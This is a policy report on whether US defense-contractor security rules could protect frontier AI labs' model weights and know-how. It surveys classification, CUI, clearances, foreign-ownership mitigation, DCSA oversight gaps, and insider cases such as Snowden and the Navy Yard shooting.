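# Defense contractor security rules as models for protecting frontier AI labs

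## What defense security rules protect, and why model weights mostly fall outside them

US companies that work for the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) have to protect the government information they handle. About 200,000 companies do this work, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some supply weapon systems and others do maintenance. Each company's obligations depend mostly on the kind of information it holds. The company may need a government clearance, its staff may need background investigations, and its computer networks may have to meet a federal security standard.

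Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also hold assets that a foreign government would want. But the defense rules cover information with some tie to the government, and the labs mostly developed these assets themselves for their own purposes.

### Three classes of protected information

Classified information gets the strictest protection. Government officials mark it Confidential if its release would cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The present system comes from Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), as the order is titled, reserves the power to classify new information to the president, the vice president, agency heads and a limited set of officials who have been delegated that power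 in writing. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. A typical example would be a study of the weak points of a missile-warning radar.

A contractor that needs that study for its work must follow the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The manual covers classified information that contractors receive from the government or develop themselves. Before seeing any of this information, the company needs a facility clearance from the government, and the employees who will read the study need their own clearances.

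Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is the middle class of information. Agencies used to invent their own labels for sensitive but unclassified papers and handled them inconsistently, so the government replaced those labels with a single category. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines CUI as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. Engineering drawings of a military aircraft part are an example, if such controls apply to them.

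The main duty for contractors that hold CUI comes from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (DFARS 7012). It requires them to protect CUI on their own systems by following NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to GAO, the standard has 110 security requirements, and the Pentagon has planned to add 24 more for CUI that belongs to critical programs or high-value assets.

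Federal contract information, or FCI, is the broadest and least sensitive class. It covers non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. An unpublished delivery schedule for army boots would count. FCI excludes material on public government websites and the details needed to process a payment. The Federal Acquisition Regulation clause *Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems* (2021) requires 15 safeguards. These are ordinary office security measures, such as letting in only authorized users and checking who they are, escorting visitors, wiping disks before throwing them out, fixing known flaws, and scanning for malicious code.

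The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors with FCI or CUI do what their contracts already require. It does not add a fourth class. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have required outside certification in more contracts. Companies must still assess themselves, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the 110 requirements also remain in force.

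### How the duties reach a company

None of these rules works like a speed limit, which binds everyone who drives. A company normally takes them on by signing something.

The CUI regulation is the most explicit about this. It binds executive branch agencies directly, but it applies to private bodies only when an agency writes CUI terms into an agreement with them, such as a contract, grant, license or memorandum of understanding. A contracting officer imposes the 15 safeguards for FCI by inserting a clause in the contract, and the contractor must pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose systems may hold or carry the information. Off-the-shelf purchases are an exception. The NISPOM applies to contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders, all of whom have a formal relationship with an agency.

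CMMC works the same way. According to GAO, a Pentagon program office decides how sensitive the data for a job will be and picks a level to match. The contracting officer puts that level in the call for bids, and a bidder has to meet it by the award. The rule that brought CMMC into contracts, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (2025), applies to contractors' unclassified systems and does not change the requirements for classified work. A firm that does both kinds of work can therefore be subject to two sets of rules, on different networks.

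The FCI clause covers only contractor systems that process, store or transmit federal contract information. A defense contractor in good standing can therefore guard one network and keep its most valuable property on another that no defense rule governs. This may matter little for a maker of aircraft parts, because its valuable drawings are often the ones the Pentagon wants protected. But an AI lab's most valuable property, its model weights, can be almost entirely separate from the information it handles under defense contracts.

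### What an AI lab guards

A lab's most obvious secret is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that together make up the model. They can be stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. The lab still has its own copy, so a theft need not leave anything missing. The lab also can't recall the stolen copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers who publish weights on purpose lose control of them once they are public.

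The other secret is know-how, meaning the techniques, methods and design choices that make one lab's models better than another's. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, call these "algorithmic insights". In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that know-how, unlike weights, is usually not stored in a single file that a lab could lock up. It is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and what staff remember. Some of it would fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor might learn it by glancing at a screen. They count 44 ways an attacker could obtain it and conclude that computer security alone is not enough to protect it.

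Model weights and know-how need different protection. A lab can try to keep few copies of its weights and watch every route by which a large file might leave, but an employee who changes jobs takes know-how along without copying anything. Defense practice has network standards for the first problem and personnel clearances and need-to-know rules for the second, which is a large part of its appeal as a model. However, the law may not let anyone apply those tools to a lab's secrets.

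### Where the law stops

The format of model weights does not exclude them from defense security rules. Executive Order 13526 covers knowledge that people can communicate and documentary material in any physical form, and the CUI regulation counts computer files and other data compilations as documents. A file of several hundred billion numbers would fit under either. The executive order would also cover a training method that one researcher explains to another in conversation.

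The subject matter is no great obstacle either. Before anyone may classify a piece of information, Obama's order requires four things to be true:

1. An official with the authority to classify is the one doing it.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it or has it under its control, or someone else produced it for the government.
3. It falls into one of the eight categories.
4. The official finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

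An official could reasonably argue that a leading model's weights meet the third and fourth conditions. The category for scientific and technological matters relating to national security is broad, and the harm from a hostile state getting the model is easy to describe. But the weights do not meet the second condition. A lab that trained a model with its own money, on its own or rented computers, for its own customers, owns the result, and the government neither produced it nor had it produced.

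The order requires a contractor that produces something it believes should be classified to protect the material and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But the order defines "information" as material that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. That definition covers a discovery made on a Pentagon project but not one that a lab makes on its own account, even if the lab holds Pentagon contracts for other work. The NISPOM does not extend protection to such discoveries, because it protects only what is already classified and does not expand what officials may classify.

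The 2016 regulation that defines CUI expressly excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, if the information did not come from an executive agency (or someone acting for one) and nobody created or held it for an agency. A lab's commercial weights closely fit that exclusion. The FCI definition also leaves them out, because it covers only information that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract.

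The order's definitions do not include "control", so if an agency paid for a training run, or held a right to decide who could use the resulting model, a government lawyer could argue that the model meets the second condition. That argument might not succeed. Some of the government's current AI policy is also not public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under the Trump administration, which had not released the system's framework as of October 2026. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covers or rule out that it includes security requirements. Some other laws, including export controls, can also apply to information that a private company made for itself.

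### One model in three places

An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a lab trains a model, and the same model ends up in three places.

The first copy is the commercial product. Anyone with a credit card can buy access, and a Pentagon office buys some accounts. The weights are not classified, and they are neither CUI nor FCI, because the lab built them for the whole market before the Pentagon office became a customer. The sale may carry no defense security clauses. GAO notes that neither the 15-safeguard clause nor DFARS 7012 applies to a contract solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. If access to a hosted model counts as a commercial service outside that exception, the 15-safeguard clause can apply to systems that hold FCI. A question that a Pentagon employee types into the model might well be FCI, and the servers that answer it also hold the weights. In that case the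 15 basic safeguards would cover the weights too, but only because they share a machine with FCI.

For the second copy, the Pentagon hires the lab to train the model further on maintenance records for a fighter aircraft, which are CUI. The lab has to keep those records on systems that meet the 110 requirements. Because the lab made the new weights for the government under a contract, they are at least FCI if they aren't intended for public release. Whether they are also CUI depends on whether the rules treat weights trained on CUI as containing it. The regulation refers to incorporating, restating or paraphrasing information in a new document, which describes a summary better than it describes a few billion slightly altered numbers. A careful contract would specify in advance whether the weights count as CUI.

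If the records had been classified, the order's rule on derivative classification would become relevant. Anyone who incorporates classified information in new material, or generates it in a new form, must carry over the original markings, and doesn't need classification authority to do so. Weights that can reproduce classified records look like a new form of those records. The original weights are still on the lab's commercial servers and have most of the tuned version's general ability, but they would not be classified.

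The third copy goes unaltered onto a classified network, where the network's controls protect it along with everything else. Lab employees who need access to classified information to service the model must hold clearances, and the lab needs a facility clearance. If the model summarizes a Secret document, the summary is Secret too. None of this makes the weights themselves classified, because under the order, information becomes classified by an official's decision, not by its location. An official might be able to classify this copy, since the government arguably controls it, but that would be odd while the lab still sold access to an identical file.

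A thief would have no reason to attack the classified network, because the first copy is the same model and the lab decides how well to protect it. The lab also decides how well to protect the know-how behind all three copies, which it never had to hand over to win either contract.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and not as a private business decision. Defense contracting is an obvious place to look for a model, because the government has spent decades telling defense companies how to keep secrets. How well have those rules worked for contractors? Would they suit a lab whose secrets are a copyable file and the knowledge of its researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals?

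## How a company is cleared to hold classified information, 1993 to 2026

Before 1993, federal agencies ran separate programs for protecting the classified information they gave to companies. President George H. W. Bush replaced these with a single National Industrial Security Program in January 1993, through Executive Order 12829, and the first edition of the program's operating manual, the NISPOM, followed in 1995. The NISPOM remained a Department of Defense manual until February 24, 2021, when it became a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. Contractors had six months to comply with most of it.

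The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) enforces the manual for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit of the program, DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems in industry.

### Getting a clearance

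A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The sponsor can do so as early as the bidding stage if the company needs to see classified information to bid. So an AI lab could not get a facility clearance just to have the government check its security. It would first need a reason to see classified information, and DCSA can end the clearance when that reason goes away.

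Suppose the Air Force wants a 60-person software company to work on a classified radar, and sponsors it. DCSA then has to find that the company:

- needs classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose
- is organized under US law (or the law of a recognized tribe) and located in the United States or its territories
- has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business
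- has cleared people in three required posts
- is not under so much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that clearing it would be against the national interest.

DCSA can also turn the company down if it judges the risk to national security unacceptable for some other reason.

The two main forms the company files are a security agreement with the government (DD Form 441) and the "Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests" (Standard Form 328, or SF 328), on which it reports such things as foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and income. The company also lists its key managers. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, explains that the essential managers must hold personal clearances at or above the level of the facility clearance before the company can get it. The government investigates the background of each of these managers.

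DCSA does not publish how long the process takes. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, reports that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* puts the average wait at 120 to 180 days or more and attributes the delays to mistakes such as unfinished foreign-ownership disclosures and organization charts that don't match the other documents. ISI has a commercial interest in the problem because it is developing software to catch these mistakes, but long waits must be common if two in three applications are returned. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while investigations continue, but it does not have to.

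### What the company has to set up

eCFR's *Procedures* requires three security posts, which US citizens must fill except in exceptional circumstances. The senior management official is accountable for the whole security system and cannot delegate that accountability to a subordinate. The facility security officer runs it from day to day. The insider threat program senior official looks for signs that an employee might misuse their access. In a small company, one person may hold more than one of these posts.

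Other directors and major shareholders don't always need clearances. With DCSA's agreement, the board can pass a resolution that excludes a director from all classified information and affirms that the director's position doesn't enable them to harm the company's classified work. The radar company could keep an uncleared venture capitalist on its board this way.

The insider-threat program has to collect and report information that might point to a threat from within. In practice, this means combining records usually kept in separate departments, such as computer logs, personnel files and security reports. Cleared employees also receive training when they start and refreshers later.

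A company with a facility clearance can keep classified material only after DCSA separately approves its ability to protect the material. This usually involves approved safes, a vault, or a "closed area" for things too large to lock in a safe. Any computer that processes classified information needs its own authorization, and the company has to appoint a security manager for those systems. Many companies avoid the expense by having their employees do classified work at a government site or another contractor's premises. GAO counts roughly 8,000 of these "access elsewhere" facilities, well over half the total.

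After that, the company inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies to DCSA that the company has done so and corrected any problems it found. DCSA is supposed to conduct its own reviews every 12 months at facilities that hold classified material or operate under a FOCI arrangement, and every 18 months at the rest, though it can change the interval according to risk. It normally gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Reviewers can examine any area or container under the company's control.

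A review ends in one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A marginal rating leads to a follow-up review within 120 days, and an unsatisfactory rating leads to one within 30 days. If the problems are serious, DCSA can "invalidate" the clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the agency it works for agrees. The last step is to revoke the clearance, after which the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

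### Secure rooms for intelligence

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and it needs more protection than a safe and a locked office. Agencies divide it into compartments, and even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs specific approval for each one. People may store, read or discuss SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), which can be a single room or an entire building.

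Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, sets common standards for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). A government accrediting official reviews the design and the plan for securing the construction site, and must accredit the finished room before anyone uses it for SCI. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that would show signs of a break-in, and must block enough sound that someone outside cannot understand a conversation. The room needs access controls and an intrusion alarm, and large air ducts need bars or another barrier. Visitors generally leave their phones outside.

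The official also considers whether the room needs protection against TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy reconstructs information from the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Depending on the location and the equipment, the room may need shielding, filters on the power lines, or more distance between the machines and the outside wall.

An ordinary facility clearance requires none of this. The radar company would need access to a SCIF only if its contract involved SCI, and even then it might be able to use a customer's.

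### Foreign owners

According to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage a classified contract. Because the definition requires only this power, DCSA does not need evidence that a foreign owner has tried to obtain secrets. DCSA does not automatically reject these companies, because the government wants foreign investment in the defense industry and has five standard arrangements for limiting what the investor can do.

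DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and definitions from the Department of Energy match the arrangements to the size of the owner's stake and its rights over the board. From mildest to most severe, they are:

| Arrangement | Typical foreign owner | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority investor with no right to a board seat | Access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | Minority investor with a right to a board seat | Access to classified information; it keeps a voice through its own director |
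| Special security agreement | Owner with effective control | Access to classified information and control of the board's security decisions |
| Proxy agreement | Owner with effective control | Most of its voting rights, which pass to cleared US citizens |
| Voting trust | Owner with effective control | Most of its voting rights and legal title to its shares |

DCSA's example of a case for a board resolution is a British citizen who holds 10 percent of a company's voting stock and has no right to name a director. In the resolution, the directors acknowledge the investment and commit to keeping the investor away from classified information. If a Danish corporation held 25 percent and had a right to board representation, the company would need a security control agreement. The Danish firm's director could still debate budgets and products, but cleared American directors would handle classified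 matters.

A special security agreement lets a foreign parent help run a company it controls. The board must have more independent, cleared directors than representatives of the parent. The company also faces limits on access to "proscribed" information, which includes Top Secret material, SCI, the secret codes and equipment that protect government communications, and nuclear weapons data. Before sharing this information with the company, an agency traditionally had to find that doing so served the national interest. In the 2020 rule, the Department of Defense relaxed this requirement for some companies with owners in closely allied countries.

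The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) classed proxy agreements and voting trusts as ways to negate foreign control, and the other three arrangements as ways only to mitigate it. Cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares and run the company with little input from the owner, who still receives the profits. The owner usually keeps a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as selling, merging or dissolving the company. In a voting trust, the owner also transfers the shares to the trustees, but this makes little difference to daily operations.

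A parent loses control of its American subsidiary under a proxy agreement or voting trust, but the subsidiary can then generally hold proscribed information without the extra limits. A parent that wants its subsidiary to do the most secret work therefore has a reason to accept the loss of control.

All five deal with investors and boards, including those of an AI lab that sought a clearance. Whether a foreign researcher on the staff may see anything classified depends instead on the rules for individual clearances.

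### How oversight has performed

DCSA does far fewer reviews than Pentagon policy calls for. In fiscal year 2023 it was responsible for reviewing 9,611 facilities and completed 3,618 reviews, a little over a third. GAO reports these figures for the five years to 2025:

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Field staff | Spending (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | $109.4 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | $103.7 |
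| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | $102.8 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | $139.0 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | $163.2 |

In the first two years, DCSA used remote monitoring instead because of the pandemic. Spending later grew, but this added few inspectors in the field. Some of the money went to replacing the National Industrial Security System (NISS), the slow and often unavailable database DCSA uses to track companies. By 2025, DCSA had about one field employee for every 38 facilities. Over much of the same period, it spent roughly $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people, and officials say they have little freedom to move that money to industrial security.

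In 2023, DCSA told the Pentagon that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry, and recommended adding 436 field positions. By September 2025, the Pentagon's intelligence and security office had adopted none of DCSA's options. Officials there said that the request lacked data and a clear enough link to policy requirements. They were also considering a larger role for the Army, Navy and Air Force, and longer gaps between reviews, which would raise DCSA's completion rate without adding inspections.

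DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. An agency that wants more staff has an incentive to report a high number, but participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA field personnel also said that long gaps between reviews increased the risk. Some recalled returning after the pandemic to find that companies had skipped software patches and updates.

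DCSA has tried to free up inspectors by moving oversight of about 5,000 lower-risk facilities, which hold no classified material on site, to a national center that works remotely. In June 2025 the center had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors to oversee them. Participants in all 12 focus groups criticized the center. One said that every facility they got back from it was "a mess". GAO found that DCSA had never fully assessed whether the center reduced risk, and in April 2026 the Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that DCSA carry out that assessment.

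The companies' own checks have problems too. Field staff said companies had "pencil whipped" some annual self-inspections, filling them in without doing the work. In half of the groups, participants said many insider-threat programs were ineffective. At one company with five employees, the program amounted to "we look at each other and that's it". That may be reasonable for such a small company, but inspectors also described programs with complete documentation and no plan for carrying it out.

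In September 2025, reviewers had recorded 1,032 vulnerabilities that companies had not yet fixed. The largest group, 231, concerned procedures, followed by 204 in training and briefings, 162 in decisions about who should have access, and 137 in required reporting. Only 111 concerned the security of information systems. Over three-quarters of the open vulnerabilities were no more than 90 days old, so companies seem to fix most problems fairly quickly once DCSA finds them.

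DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. A violation is a breach of the manual that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Most involved data spills, where classified information ends up on an unclassified system, for instance when someone pastes a Secret figure into an ordinary email. Companies reported most of the violations themselves, and investigating and closing one took 67 days on average.

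That works out to roughly one violation for every 15 facilities, but the count mainly covers mistakes that honest people noticed and admitted. An employee who copies documents for a foreign intelligence service tries to avoid being reported, and leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing. A company with no violations may have had no losses, or it may have failed to notice them. GAO does not say how often each of the five review ratings was given, and even a "superior" rating measures how well a company follows the manual, not how many secrets it has kept.

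DCSA collects reports of suspicious contacts. In 2023 it identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that likely involved foreign attempts to get classified information and technology from industry. The reports don't show how often such attempts succeed. There is also no comparison group, since every company that holds classified information is required to follow these rules. The rules may well prevent a great deal of theft. Public records show that the government often fails to check whether companies follow them, but not how much is stolen anyway.

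### Ownership checks beyond classified work

Historically, companies that did sensitive defense work without access to classified information were not reviewed for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the duties to disclose and mitigate FOCI applied only to companies with facility clearances. Congress decided to change this in Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, but the Pentagon did not propose the contract rules that would put the change into effect until May 7, 2026.

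Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), companies competing for defense contracts worth more than $5 million would have to file an SF 328 and identify their beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own or control the company. Covered subcontractors would have to do the same. A contracting officer could not award or modify a contract, or extend it by exercising an option, unless NISS listed the company as eligible. If DCSA found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a plan for reducing it when it won the contract and carry out the plan within 90 days.

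Purchases of commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior Pentagon official decided that a particular contract posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The Pentagon has not yet named that official. A lab that sold the Pentagon ordinary access to a commercial AI model would probably be exempt by default, but the official could bring the contract under the rule. Even then, the review would cover who owns the lab, and the rule would not require the lab to store its model weights any differently.

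The Pentagon expects the rule to affect 37,740 companies. It started with the 3,774 companies that win suitable contracts in an average year, then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder. The estimate is rough, but it is about three times the number of cleared facilities that DCSA oversees, so the workload would be much larger than it is now.

DCSA has begun to prepare. GAO found that DCSA added 76 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025 and placed 42 of them at headquarters, partly for this work. The first part of the new database is for assessing foreign ownership. But industry representatives told GAO that getting a change such as a new owner approved in NISS could take a year, and that companies could submit only one change at a time. If such delays continued once NISS status decided who could win a contract, a company might lose work because of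 a backlog rather than its ownership.

Industry raised this concern before comments closed on July 6, 2026. CODSIA (2026), a council of defense trade associations, asked the Pentagon to expand DCSA's capacity first, run a pilot and phase the rule in. It also urged the Pentagon not to introduce the rule the way the government had introduced its ICD 705 and TEMPEST requirements.

Congress may widen the rule before it takes effect. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a provision in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill that would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000. The provision's supporters want to stop smaller contractors from avoiding ownership disclosure. In July 2026 the bill was awaiting action on the Senate floor, and the Pentagon's rule was still a proposal.

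## How a person is cleared, and the failures of periodic checks, 1953 to 2018

A facility clearance covers the company, but each employee who handles classified information also needs a personnel clearance, the government's finding that it can trust that person with secrets. The system grew out of three presidential orders. In 1953, Executive Order 10450 required agencies to investigate their employees and keep only those whose employment was clearly consistent with national security. In 1960, Executive Order 10865 gave contractors' employees a way to contest a denial. It followed a Supreme Court ruling in favor of a defense contractor's engineer who had lost his clearance on the word of witnesses he never got to question. In 1995, Executive Order 12968 set common rules for everyone with access to classified information, whether they worked for an agency or a company.

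### From sponsor to clearance

An individual needs a sponsor to get a clearance, as a company does, and normally has to be a US citizen. At a contractor, the facility security officer starts the request. DCSA may reject a request that lacks a prime contract number, according to its *Processing an Applicant for an Industrial Personnel Security Clearance*. An AI lab therefore can't use the process to screen researchers who handle only its own model weights.

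The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the "Questionnaire for National Security Positions". Its 29 sections cover topics such as past homes and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, arrests, debts and drug use. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, describes the form as voluntary in its printed instructions, but warns that it can't complete an investigation without the answers and that a false answer can lead to prosecution.

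The sponsoring agency runs quick database checks and may then grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. ClearedJobs.Net's *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that thirteen agencies let people start work early more than 144,000 times in 2025, saving an estimated 132 days per case.

The depth of the full investigation depends on the job. In 2013, a contractor's Secret clearance cost $210 per person and mainly required checks of police, credit and other records. A Top Secret clearance cost $3,959 because investigators also interviewed the applicant and people who knew them. Those prices come from the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013). The government later sorted investigations into five numbered tiers, with Secret in Tier 3 and Top Secret in Tier 5, and has since replaced these with three: low, moderate and high. Secret clearances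 now fall under moderate and Top Secret under high, although both tiers also include jobs that need no clearance. In early 2026, the fastest 90 percent of initial high-tier investigations took 57 days on average, against a goal of 45.

A government adjudicator reads the investigators' file and decides whether the person is eligible. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a contractor's employee who faces a denial receives the reasons in writing and can reply and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

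An eligible person can see a particular secret only if the agency also grants them a clearance and they have a "need to know" that information for their work, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process* (2026), a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. In 2013, about 4.6 million people were eligible through the Pentagon, but only 2.5 million had access to anything classified.

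### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators at every agency apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) put into effect in June 2017. Before then, agencies used one set of criteria for most clearances and another for sensitive compartmented information, and the two differed greatly on foreign preference, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017). The table gives an example of what might count against an applicant under each of the 13 guidelines, based on SEAD 4 and Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues' summary, *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*.

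| Guideline | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting espionage or sabotage against the country |
| B. Foreign influence | Close relatives whom a foreign government could pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Taking a post in a foreign government |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the SF-86 |
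| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no visible source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking on the job |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Using illegal drugs while cleared |
| I. Psychological conditions | Not following treatment for a condition that impairs judgment |
| J. Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Storing protected files on an unauthorized system |
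| L. Outside activities | Unreported work for a foreign organization |
| M. Use of information technology | Entering a computer system without permission |

Under ODNI's directive *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the adjudicator makes an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, favorable facts included, instead of calculating a score. For any troubling conduct, the adjudicator considers how serious, recent and frequent it was, its circumstances and motive, how old the person was, and whether they acted voluntarily. The adjudicator also considers signs of lasting change, the chance of a repeat, and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure the person. Concerns under one guideline can be enough to deny an application. The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

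### A worked case

Suppose the radar company from the previous section sponsors an engineer for a Secret clearance. She grew up in Shanghai, moved to the United States 18 years ago and is now a citizen. Her parents still live in Shanghai, she calls them every week, and she owns half of their apartment. She also has $40,000 of credit card debt from the year her husband was out of work, and some of it is with collection agencies.

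The debt is the easier problem. Guideline F treats unpaid debts as a warning sign, partly because people short of money may do illegal things to get it. But it makes allowance for debts caused by events largely outside a person's control, such as a job loss, if the person then acted responsibly. If the engineer agreed to a repayment plan a year ago and has kept to it, the adjudicator will probably be satisfied.

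Her parents are a harder issue. Under Guideline B, the adjudicator must assess whether a foreign contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation, and consider whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets, as China is. The guideline excuses casual and infrequent contact, but a weekly call to her parents is neither. Her best argument is that her ties to the United States are so deep that she would resolve any conflict in its favor. Her husband, children at school and 18 years of work here all support that argument. The apartment may not matter much if her share is small compared with what she owns in America.

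The two guidelines also interact, since a foreign intelligence officer could offer to pay off her debts as well as threaten her parents. The adjudicator could approve her, approve her with a warning about future conduct, or recommend an exception if some measure would make the risk manageable. A refusal would also be defensible. If her parents lived in Toronto, Guideline B would raise little concern. If she had deliberately left the apartment off her SF-86, the omission could hurt her case more than the apartment itself.

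### The years between investigations

A background investigation describes a person at one moment. In 2013, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years, Secret every ten and Confidential every fifteen. Between investigations, it relied on cleared people, their colleagues and their supervisors to report problems. The Pentagon received about 45,000 such reports a year, roughly one for every hundred eligible people, and most came from the person concerned.

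A pilot project showed how much periodic checks missed. Researchers ran automated record checks on 3,370 Army soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, and found unreported adverse information on 731 of them, or 21.7 percent. Much of it was minor, but 99 people had serious problems such as drug abuse or domestic violence. The Army revoked the clearances of 55 and suspended the access of the other 44.

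Even a perfect check would prevent only one of the two kinds of insider failure. A vetting failure occurs when the government clears someone it should have refused, or fails to notice that a cleared person has become a risk. An access failure occurs when a cleared person can reach far more than their job requires. Preventing access failures depends on how an organization sets up its computers and enforces need to know.

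### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), took classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number he took at more than 1.5 million. The review is harshly critical of Snowden, and its investigators did not directly interview him or his NSA colleagues, but it describes in detail the checks he passed.

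The CIA, where Snowden worked earlier, had the most information about him. One supervisor there recorded counseling him about his behavior six times in about seven months. When he moved to an NSA contractor in 2009, the NSA looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing adverse and approved him. Soon afterwards, an entry appeared in his record that later led the CIA to refuse him access, but the database did not alert the NSA. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known.

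The investigators who finished Snowden's periodic reinvestigation in May 2011 never confirmed his CIA employment or spoke to his supervisors there. They did not independently check a past security violation that he had reported himself, and they obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. They found nothing adverse. He began mass downloads in July 2012, about four years before his next reinvestigation would have been due.

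The failure to control access was at least as serious. Snowden was a systems administrator in Hawaii, and he copied internal web pages in bulk using ordinary download tools already available on the NSA's classified networks. He also searched other employees' personal drives and talked several colleagues into giving him their login credentials. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but accepted his explanation. Sharing the CIA's concerns might have kept Snowden out, but it would not have limited what another administrator could copy.

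The agencies have since fixed the database alert, but problems with access took longer to fix. In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee cited a Pentagon inspector general's finding that the NSA had not yet effectively carried out its post-Snowden security improvements.

### The Navy Yard shooting

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, used his valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard and killed 12 people. He was not after secrets, but his history shows how warning signs about him failed to reach the people who needed to know.

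Seattle police had arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out a car's tires. He told his clearance investigator that he had "deflated" them, and OPM did not obtain the police report. Seattle was on OPM's list of 450 police departments that did not fully cooperate with background investigators, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014). The Navy cleared him in 2008 on condition that he sort out his debts, and nobody checked whether he did.

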